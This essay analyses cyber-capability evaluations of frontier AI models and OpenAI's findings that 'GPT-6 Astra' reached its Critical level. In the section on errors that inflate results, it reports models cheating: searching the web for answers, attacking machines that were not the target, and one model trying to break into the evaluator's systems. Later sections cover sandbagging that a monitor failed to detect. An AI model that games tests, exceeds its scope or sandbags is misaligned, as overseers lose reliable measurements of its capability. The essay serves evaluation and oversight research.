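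## What a cyber test can and cannot show

When a developer formally finds that a model has crossed a cyber-capability threshold, it usually supports the finding with tests. These tests differ greatly in how closely they match the threshold's wording, and the cheapest to run tend to match it least.

### The ladder of tests

Question sets are the weakest kind of cyber test. The model answers multiple-choice or open-ended questions about security, and a high score shows that it knows the subject. The score gives almost no direct evidence of whether the model can use that knowledge to break into anything. Question sets are weak evidence even for thresholds about helping human attackers, because a search engine might have helped just as much. Controlled trials are better for those thresholds. Researchers give some people the model and others ordinary tools, then compare how they do. Such trials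 are expensive, and as Goemans, Buhl and colleagues note in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model gets a computer with hacking tools and must find a hidden string, which might require taking apart a compiled program or exploiting a flaw in a website. Grading is easy because the model either finds the string or doesn't. But the tasks are self-contained, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that the model is explicitly told to capture a flag, while a real attacker's situation is much more ambiguous. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. They warned that tests at the time concentrated on exploiting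 flaws and often neglected other parts of an attack, such as scouting the target and avoiding detection.

A harder kind of test gives the model a known flaw in real software and asks it to write a working exploit. Two such benchmarks came out in May 2026. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and must use the flaw to run unauthorized code. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8 and gives the model the patch instead of a triggering input. Even a perfect score on either benchmark would not show that the model can find such flaws itself, which OpenAI's zero-day condition requires. A V8 exploit is also only one step in a longer attack, since it gives control of roughly one browser tab.

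Cyber ranges test whether a model can keep a long attack going. The Last Ones, a range built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. This is much closer to the thresholds that describe whole attacks, such as Meta's Cyber 1. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the institute's ranges as small networks that the attacker has already entered. AISI notes elsewhere that they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that there is no penalty for setting off an alert. A model that finishes a range has shown that it can plan and persist, but it hasn't had to break in or stay hidden.

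When a model searches current software for zero-days, it cannot have memorised the answers, and people use the software it is tested on. Success is direct evidence for part of OpenAI's zero-day condition. A reader still needs to know whether the model exploited the flaw or only found it, and whether success on a few programs would extend to "many" critical systems. The second question is harder to judge from a list of the flaws a model found, because the list does not show how many programs it searched without finding one.

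Attacks on defended targets come closest to what the strictest thresholds describe. AISI came close to this in July 2026, when its engineers used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform, with detection systems and defences identical to those of the live platform. AISI reported that every model found something worth fixing. Finding weaknesses is still much less than carrying out a complete attack, and one organisation's platform is a small sample. Testers also can't attack other people's power stations or hospitals, so a claim about critical systems nearly always involves some extrapolation.

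### Errors that inflate a result

Contamination is hard to avoid in benchmarks built from known flaws, because the patch is usually public and sometimes a finished exploit is too. Some of ExploitGym's Linux flaws come from a Google programme that keeps working exploits and detailed write-ups, which a model may have read in training. Evaluators can use private tasks, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, or recent ones. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) limited a test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) to 12 attacks reported after every tested model's training data ended. OpenAI built a newer version of ExploitBench for Astra because it was also concerned about contamination. But recent tasks help only until new models train on them, and a model with internet access can look up an answer it never saw in training.

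Sometimes a model's solution is evidence that the model didn't memorise it. Published exploits for one V8 flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time. Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee had once discussed with an earlier exploit's author and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique.

Cheating is a separate problem, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The tasks require hacking within stated limits, and nobody prompted the models to exceed them. A language model monitor read the full record of each run and flagged violations. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples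 of cheating that people had identified by hand. It can still miss cases, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the test software for the answer. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often.

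These are rates of attempts, so they don't mean that a tenth of AISI's published successes are false. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand and know of no cheating that reached the published results. But a score is less trustworthy if the team that produced it hasn't read the transcripts. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning isn't reliable either. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

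At worst, cheating makes a measurement meaningless. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

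A grader can also accept the wrong result. Some benchmarks count a crash as success, although crashing a program is only an early step towards taking it over. Lee and Brumley found that publicly available models routinely crashed V8 but almost never managed to run their own code. Their benchmark therefore scores 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to gaining full control. For example, to check whether a model can read memory that should be off limits, the grader puts a random number there and requires the model's code to fetch it. It then repeats the check with the memory rearranged, so code that relies on a copied address will fail.

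ExploitGym counts a run as a success if it captures a flag and an AI judge finds that it did so through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, and 157 of them counted as successes. The lower figure is the right measure of whether the model can exploit a given flaw. The higher figure may be a better measure of whether it can break into a given target, since an attacker who finds an easier way in still gets in. However, the higher figure may include runs that merely copied a public exploit, which the judge is also meant to reject.

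Both figures come from runs with standard defences switched off. One of those defences places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker has to find them first. Wang and colleagues report that switching the defences on reduced success substantially but not to zero. Lee and Brumley left every defence on, and Mythos Preview still ran its own code in V8 for 18 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened targets, so this smaller result is more relevant to it than 157 exploits against weakened programs.

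### Errors that deflate a result

Evaluators usually limit how much a model can do in one attempt, often by capping the tokens (words and word fragments) it reads and writes. Until late 2025 these limits rarely mattered much, because models got stuck long before reaching them. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular published evidence that this had changed. They ran newer and older models on their private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns (steps by the model) at Irregular.

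AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An attacker could easily afford these larger budgets, since the average run at AISI's limit cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and AISI and Irregular could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the tools around them.

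Later work made the problem look larger. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

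The right budget depends on the threshold. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at low budgets are informative about attackers with few resources, and results at high budgets about well-funded ones. The kind of limit also matters. ExploitGym gives each model two hours. Lee and Brumley criticise this because a model on slow servers gets fewer turns, so they set a limit of 300 turns instead.

Weak tools can also hide an ability. GPT-5.5 got most of the way to taking over V8 through one flaw with Lee and Brumley's standard tools, and all the way with OpenAI's own coding tool. Refusals can hide an ability as well, so AISI has developers' safety filters switched off when it wants to measure what a model can do. Wang and colleagues also ran their main tests without safeguards.

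A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. In December 2025 AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting it. METR has since observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A model would probably need to do this to sandbag, but the observation isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol sandbagged.

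### Why success and failure carry different weight

A verified working exploit that a model wrote without help shows that the model can write one, even if it fails in later tests. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed in that set-up. In ExploitGym, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 on 15. But Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, out of the two hours allowed, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the newer model was worse at writing exploits or gave up too soon.

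Chance can also hide a capability when evaluators run a task only a few times. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. It would fail five runs in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the evaluators would probably record that it can't do the task. An attacker who could try 50 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. On a defended network, though, the attacker might get only one try before somebody noticed, so the low success rate would be real protection.

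However, breaking one hardened browser once shows only that a model can break that browser, not that it can do the same to "many hardened real-world critical systems". To rule out luck, McFadyen and colleagues credit a model with reaching a task only if it solves it in at least two separate runs. A developer can still support a claim that a model meets a threshold with a varied set of well-documented successes. To claim that a model is below the threshold, the developer needs to argue that the model failed because it lacks the capability.

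### The inability argument

That argument has a standard form. Developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries (Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026)). In an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches, the developer reasons that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. Goemans and colleagues worked out a version for hacking. Their main example is a model that might enable a technically minded non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. In simplified form, the premises are:

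1. The developer has identified the important ways in which the model could help with familiar kinds of attack, and has tested the easiest. A model that can't help with those won't help with harder ones.
2. If the model makes some new kind of attack possible, which nobody could have tested for, the developer will notice after release and respond in time.
3. The test tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks, so a model that fails the tests would also fail in practice.
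4. The pass mark is in the right place, because evaluators know how people at each level of skill score without the model.
5. The model scored below the pass mark.
6. The evaluators brought out as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could.
7. The model did not sandbag.

If all seven hold, the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk, even without safeguards. The argument no longer establishes this if any one of them fails, though the model may still be harmless.

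Today's strongest models clearly score too high to support a claim that they fall short of an apprentice. By March 2026, AISI had found that the best models could frequently complete apprentice-level tasks and occasionally expert-level ones. A developer can still argue that a model falls short of a harder standard, such as OpenAI's Critical level, but the premises about the tasks and the pass mark are then weaker, because few tests resemble an attack on a hardened critical system and few people have been available to set a human standard on the longest tasks. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its capture-the-flag suite, and has few such timings for the six longest tasks.

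The budget studies cast the most doubt on the premise that evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for what attackers might add later. That is sensible, but the jump from 2 hours to 14 suggests the margin would have to be very large. Their template also relies on the developer to act if monitoring reveals a new kind of attack, and they acknowledge that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

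When a test is unreliable, evaluators may have to rely on other evidence. METR decided that its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was unreliable, but still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on OpenAI than a result from METR's own tests would have.

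### Saturation, and what replaces a worn-out test

A test is saturated when every strong model scores near the top, so the scores no longer distinguish them. In AISI's capture-the-flag suite, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. AISI could tell that both models were at least that good but could not measure how much better they were. It has kept the low limit partly because success rates without it are too high to estimate a maximum task length. The limit keeps models comparable but understates what all of them can do.

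A near-perfect score on a cyber test is poor evidence that a model has reached a threshold harder than the test's hardest task. Two models may also both score near the maximum even though one can only just complete that task and the other can complete much harder ones.

Evaluators have mostly responded by moving to harder tests. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it, according to Cheng and colleagues, so the company had the model hunt for real zero-days. ExploitBench and ExploitGym followed within weeks. ExploitGym grew out of CyberGym, an earlier benchmark that only required a model to reproduce a crash. Some of the new tests are already too easy. Mythos Preview successfully attacked every contract in Anthropic's updated smart-contract test the first time the company reported results from it. By September, OpenAI was reporting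 100% for Astra on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym, which could still distinguish stronger models. AISI plans tougher ranges with active defences, which would test an ability that its current ranges don't.

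## How OpenAI's determinations moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In under nine months, OpenAI went from rating its most capable cyber model below High to rating GPT-6 Astra Critical, the top level in its framework. It also replaced most of its tests and went from saying it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold to saying that a model meets one.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's determination |
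|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, without definitive evidence that it is |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Meets Critical |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Treated as High, below Critical |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |

### How GPT-5.3-Codex came to be "treated as" High

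OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains why the company put GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 built for programming, below High. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It tested these skills with professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, a set of cyber ranges, and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership reviewed the results and decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough for High.

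OpenAI described excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that failed any of them was probably below that level. A model that passed all three might still fail against a real company, because OpenAI's ranges had no defenders to interrupt an attack and were less cluttered than real networks.

Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, but that it could not rule this out and would apply the High safeguards as a precaution. What OpenAI had already said about its tests would hardly have supported a stronger claim.

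The test results changed less than OpenAI's determination did. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag tasks. Its CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%, about three more successes in roughly 100 runs. OpenAI had used CVE-Bench as its test of consistency, the quality it had found lacking in GPT-5.2-Codex. The large improvement was on the cyber ranges, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. However, a model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario, so the pass rate is weak evidence of consistency.

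OpenAI also relied on what its staff saw in the records of the runs. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model they had seen reliably keep an attack going over an unstable connection. But in a scenario where it had to get past detection software, it succeeded at first by exploiting a mistake in OpenAI's set-up, then failed once OpenAI fixed the mistake. The precaution still seems reasonable on this evidence.

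### From 7 August to 1 September

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it cited evaluations over "the past few days" and expert assessments but gave no scores and described no tests. It had reached the conclusion only the night before. OpenAI explained how it was responding, but readers could not judge whether the response was warranted.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI said it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra meets the threshold. This time it cited results from a public benchmark, a newer version of that benchmark, and attacks on a browser and an operating system. Fortune (2026) accurately reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that meets the threshold, but the article isn't further evidence for OpenAI's finding.

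OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is a better source than the announcement because the two differ on some details. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had tested Astra against a "hardened" browser, but according to the card, Astra's first success was against a build that lacked some of the released product's protections. That difference matters to the threshold. OpenAI also announced that Astra had combined multiple flaws to take over the operating system, whereas the finished exploit described in the card used one, but the number of flaws hardly matters to the threshold.

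By 20 October, the card's change log listed revisions on 9, 22 and 29 September. They clarify how OpenAI tested the model's alignment, correct its scores on a health benchmark and add appendices on other products. None changes the section on Astra's cyber capabilities, but the 22 September appendix adds an important number, Astra's score on the newer version of the benchmark.

### What the benchmarks add

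None of the three tests behind the February decision contributed to the September one. OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench because its models had saturated them, and it no longer reported its cyber ranges. The two system cards therefore can't show how much better Astra is than GPT-5.3-Codex at any particular task.

Astra's best-known result is 100% on ExploitBench, the test built on known V8 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI gives full marks for a flaw if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts, so Astra succeeded at least once on every flaw but may have failed many of the attempts.

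OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, and exploited that instead. The result would still be useful to an attacker, but it is evidence of the model's memory of published flaws as much as of its skill at writing exploits.

OpenAI therefore built a refreshed version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5%, which is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since it is not a whole number of flaws out of 20. Contamination does not necessarily account for the whole drop from 100%. The original benchmark counts the best of five attempts and gives partial credit, which a plain success rate does not, and the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

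During the refreshed test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the task. OpenAI reported this in one sentence, but this result is more relevant to the Critical threshold than either score, because the threshold is about undisclosed flaws.

OpenAI later ran the same tests on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that it placed below Critical. Comparing the two models gives some idea of which results separate the levels.

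| Test | What the model has to do | Astra (Critical) | GPT-6 Sol (below Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8 | 100% | 81.7% |
| ExploitBench, refreshed | Exploit V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

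The models' scores differ most in relative terms on the refreshed ExploitBench and on Sandbox Bench, where memory can help least. SEC-bench Pro distinguishes poorly between capability levels. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, scored 79.1%, not far behind Astra. OpenAI also found that the benchmark's public grader didn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second check by an AI agent.

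Sandbox Bench is OpenAI's own test, and all but one of its 22 flaws were zero-days. The targets are runtimes (programs that run other code), parsers (which read files in a particular format) and egress proxies (which control what a system may send to the internet). Astra got the source code and had to break into each target to retrieve a hidden string. It broke into four of five runtimes, five of fourteen parsers and one of three proxies. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into only one target, a runtime.

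The gap between 10 and 1 is too large to be luck, and at least nine of Astra's ten successes were against software with no patch available. But the targets were not especially well defended. OpenAI says it doesn't depend on this software for security, because it surrounds the software with further barriers such as containers and hardened virtual machines. Sandbox Bench is therefore good evidence that Astra can exploit zero-days in a range of programs, but weak evidence that it can do so in hardened ones.

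### The browser and the operating system

OpenAI's most relevant evidence comes from long laboratory attacks on real products. Its staff gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools such as debuggers. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. The experts in charge could step in for safety and to check results, but they were not allowed to share their knowledge or ideas, or to steer the research.

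OpenAI imposed this rule because a human expert usually guides AI-assisted security research, pointing the model at a promising part of the program and stopping it from wasting time on dead ends. A success with that help would be weak evidence of what the model can do alone.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then determined that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official stable release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. The total of 41 hours is a better estimate than 29 of how long Astra needed to break the version people use, though it might have needed more or less time if it had started with that version.

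In the operating-system test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened configuration and built a working exploit within 12 hours. The exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would need some access to the computer before using it, so it would usually be a later step in a longer attack.

OpenAI doesn't report how often Astra failed at this kind of task. The card describes "several" evaluations on real targets, "including" a browser and an operating-system kernel (the core of the operating system). Astra may have succeeded in two tries out of two, or succeeded twice and failed a number of times. Either record would show equally well that Astra can break a hardened product, but it would be much weaker evidence about hardened products in general if Astra had failed against most of the others.

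### The evidence against the threshold's wording

OpenAI does not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra met. Nearly all the internal tests concern the zero-day condition, so that is the one to check.

The evidence is strongest on *without human intervention*. People chose the targets, supplied the source code, and told Astra to try again when its browser attack failed on the released version. Telling it to try again is literally an intervention, but it gave Astra no technical help, and an attacker with little skill could notice the failure and do the same. The source code is a more serious reservation, because the owners of many important systems keep theirs private. OpenAI has some evidence that Astra can manage without it, though that evidence is about understanding programs, which is only part of exploiting them. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how compiled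 programs behave, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The browser also seems to meet the requirement that targets be *hardened*, since an official stable release has its production defences, which is what "hardened" normally means. The operating system is harder to judge because OpenAI calls its configuration hardened without describing it. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

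The phrase *all severity levels* is presumably meant to exclude models that can exploit only minor flaws, though taken literally it requires exploits for minor flaws as well as serious ones. OpenAI did not publish severity ratings for the browser and operating system flaws, but exploiting them had serious results. Astra gained control outside the browser's sandbox in one case and full control of the machine in the other. I'd count this clause as met on any sensible reading, even though OpenAI has not demonstrated it for each severity level.

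Whether the targets were *critical systems* depends on what "critical" means. OpenAI describes the products it tested as "widely deployed", which doesn't mean the same thing. A browser and an operating-system kernel could be called critical because hospitals, banks and governments depend on them. But the catastrophes OpenAI says it wants to prevent involve industrial control systems, other critical infrastructure and international finance, as well as attacks that spread through widely used software. None of its published tests was on an industrial control system or a bank's network. Those systems run on ordinary operating systems, so an operating-system exploit could help an attacker reach them, but it would not be enough by itself to shut down a power station.

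The evidence is weakest on whether the targets count as "many". A browser and a kernel are only two targets, which wouldn't normally be called "many". The zero-days in V8 add little variety, because V8 is part of a browser. Sandbox Bench adds at most ten more programs, but they don't clearly count as hardened or critical.

OpenAI could reply that browsers and kernels are among the most heavily defended software, so a model that can break both could probably break many easier targets. This is the best argument for the finding, and I think it is mostly right. But Astra failed on 12 of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets, including nine of the fourteen parsers, which should have been easier than a browser. Perhaps it had less time for each, and another day of work would have changed the result. Still, the failures show that success against one hard target doesn't guarantee success against a less protected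 one.

OpenAI's published evidence indicates that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in at least two heavily defended products with almost no human help, which is far beyond what GPT-5.3-Codex had shown in February. The claim that Astra can do the same in many critical systems is a plausible extrapolation, so it is appropriate that OpenAI says it "believes" Astra meets the threshold.

The plain-language version of the finding at the top of OpenAI's announcement is easier to support. It is looser about severity and targets, and it describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which would be true even if a person guided some of the steps. OpenAI's tests were stricter than this about human help, so the phrase understates how strict they were. The looser wording about targets also hides the largest gap in the evidence.

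The other Critical condition requires a model to plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a single broad goal. The browser test involved breaking one product in a laboratory, which is different from getting into an organisation and moving through its network. One could still argue that the test qualifies, since Astra started with little more than an objective. The UK government's later test of both Astra models, on a company network with no planted way in, is more relevant to this condition (AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). OpenAI did not have that report when it made its finding in September.

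### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system, their detailed configurations and how the exploits worked. Its stated reason, that some systems may still be unpatched, is a good one, since even a product's name would tell attackers where to look for a serious flaw. OpenAI says it promptly reported the flaws to the maintainers and had Astra write suggested patches.

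The secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether the clauses about hardened targets and human intervention were met. An outside expert can't say how well defended the target was without knowing its name and configuration, and without the full records of the runs, nobody outside can confirm that the supervisors kept to their rule about not helping.

Some of the missing information would be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI could say how many products it tested without naming them, and it could publish pass marks for the cyber tests. For most of its biology tests, the card gives an "indicative threshold" next to the model's score, so a reader can see how close Astra came. The text gives no such figures for the cyber tests, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell, for example, what score on Sandbox Bench would have counted against a Critical finding.

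The card also leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning about Astra's capabilities. It presents the test results and the conclusion, but does not explain how the results satisfy each clause of the threshold. The group may have carefully discussed whether two products amount to "many". It may also have decided that the precise wording mattered less than the clear jump in ability. Even a short summary of that reasoning would let outsiders apply the same standard to the next model.

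### Findings that a model is below a level

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna below Critical on 22 September, on less evidence than it had used for Astra. It cites only automated tests and doesn't mention giving either model the browser or operating-system task. Its main argument is that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already placed below Critical, and that Luna did worse. The Safety Advisory Group judged this sufficient. The conclusion is probably right, given how far both models trail Astra on new flaws, but it depends on the earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol being right. OpenAI also still described itself as "treating" the new models as High, the cautious wording it had used in February.

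It will be harder to support a finding that a model is below a threshold when the model is as capable as Astra. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result doesn't suggest that it sandbags of its own accord. Nor does the result undermine the finding that Astra meets Critical, because a model can't fake a working exploit by holding back. But to place a later model as capable as Astra below a threshold, a developer will need more evidence than a low score and a transcript that shows no sign of sandbagging.

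Google said that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical capability level. OpenAI was in a similar position in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex had passed every test meant to warn of High capability. OpenAI said that it could not rule out High, and applied the safeguards. Google's conclusion that its model was below the critical level is a stronger claim, and better elicitation could prove it wrong.

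That doesn't make Google less careful, because a model can trigger Google's alert threshold while still well short of the level itself. Google and OpenAI also define their levels differently, so Google's statement doesn't indicate how Gemini 3.1 Pro would fare against OpenAI's Critical level.

### The newest models

A determination applies to one model, not to every model with a similar name. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol are in the same family but on different sides of the Critical threshold. Likewise, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result can't be carried over to Gemini 4. In a headline about a Gemini 4 model, "hit Google's cyber threshold" could refer to the alert threshold or to the level itself.

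GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to approved security customers on 5 November, is a version of Astra tuned for security work. OpenAI formally rates the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, calls the model "a major leap in security research", but that phrase doesn't commit the company to any specific claim.

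According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classified as high severity. These numbers are much larger than any in the Astra card, but they again come from an operating system and a browser. They are therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI's models can break such software repeatedly than that the models can break many different kinds of critical system.

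OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and separates the evaluations that "inform the assessment of Critical cybersecurity capabilities" from those that are only informational. This should help readers see which results the company considers relevant to the threshold, which the September card left unclear. The heading names only the level OpenAI was assessing, so it would be wrong to quote it as a finding that the model is Critical.

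Anthropic's policy contains no cyber threshold, so Claude Mythos 5.2, its counterpart to Astra, can't have a determination of this kind. Comparing the two models on this point would require assessing Mythos 5.2 against OpenAI's definition of Critical.

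## What outside evaluators add

Nobody outside OpenAI can fully check the browser and operating-system attacks behind its finding that Astra is Critical, but outside evaluators can run their own tests, which could produce different results. The value of those results depends on how much freedom the evaluator had and how many attempts it made.

### Who pays, who picks the model and who can stop publication

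Taxpayers fund government institutes such as the UK's AISI, so these institutes have little financial reason to please developers. But AISI still needs the companies' cooperation. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as "voluntary collaborations", so a company that disliked its reports could presumably stop supplying unreleased models. The developer also decides which version AISI receives. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a way around them and OpenAI updated them. But according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

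A private firm that works with developers is in a more awkward position. Irregular says it "worked with OpenAI" to evaluate Astra. It doesn't say whether OpenAI paid, who chose the version it tested, or whether OpenAI could change the text. Irregular's tests also appear in the safety documents of OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. This gives the firm a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers, but also a reason to treat them consistently.

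Testers with only public access can publish without anyone's permission. But with a closed model, they have to test whatever version the developer is offering at the time, with its safeguards on, so a low score may only show that the model refused. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, testers can choose an exact version and keep it, and other people can repeat the test.

| Kind of tester | Who pays | Who chooses the version | Who could edit or block the results |
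|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute (AISI on Mythos Preview) | The public | Anthropic, which had not released the model | AISI's report doesn't say |
| Firm working with the developer (Irregular on Astra) | Irregular's report doesn't say | Irregular's report doesn't say, but OpenAI controlled access | Irregular's report doesn't say |
| Tester with public access only | The tester or its funders | The developer for a closed model, the tester for open weights | Normally nobody else |

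The blanks in the table would be easy to fill. The ExploitGym paper (Wang et al.) states that the academics designed the benchmark and the methods, while companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some experiments. Two sentences like that give readers most of what they need to know, though these omit who could block publication.

Some outside analysts do no testing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines published scores on about fifteen benchmarks. Many of the scores came from developers' own system cards. Epoch AI was free to reach and publish a different conclusion from Anthropic's, but its analysis is not a second measurement, because any mistake in a developer's measurements would carry over into it.

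Outside evaluators can also share materials with each other. AISI built its advanced capture-the-flag tasks with Irregular and another security firm, Crystal Peak Security, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If AISI and Irregular agree about a model, that is slightly weaker confirmation than if they had worked separately.

### AISI on Claude Mythos Preview

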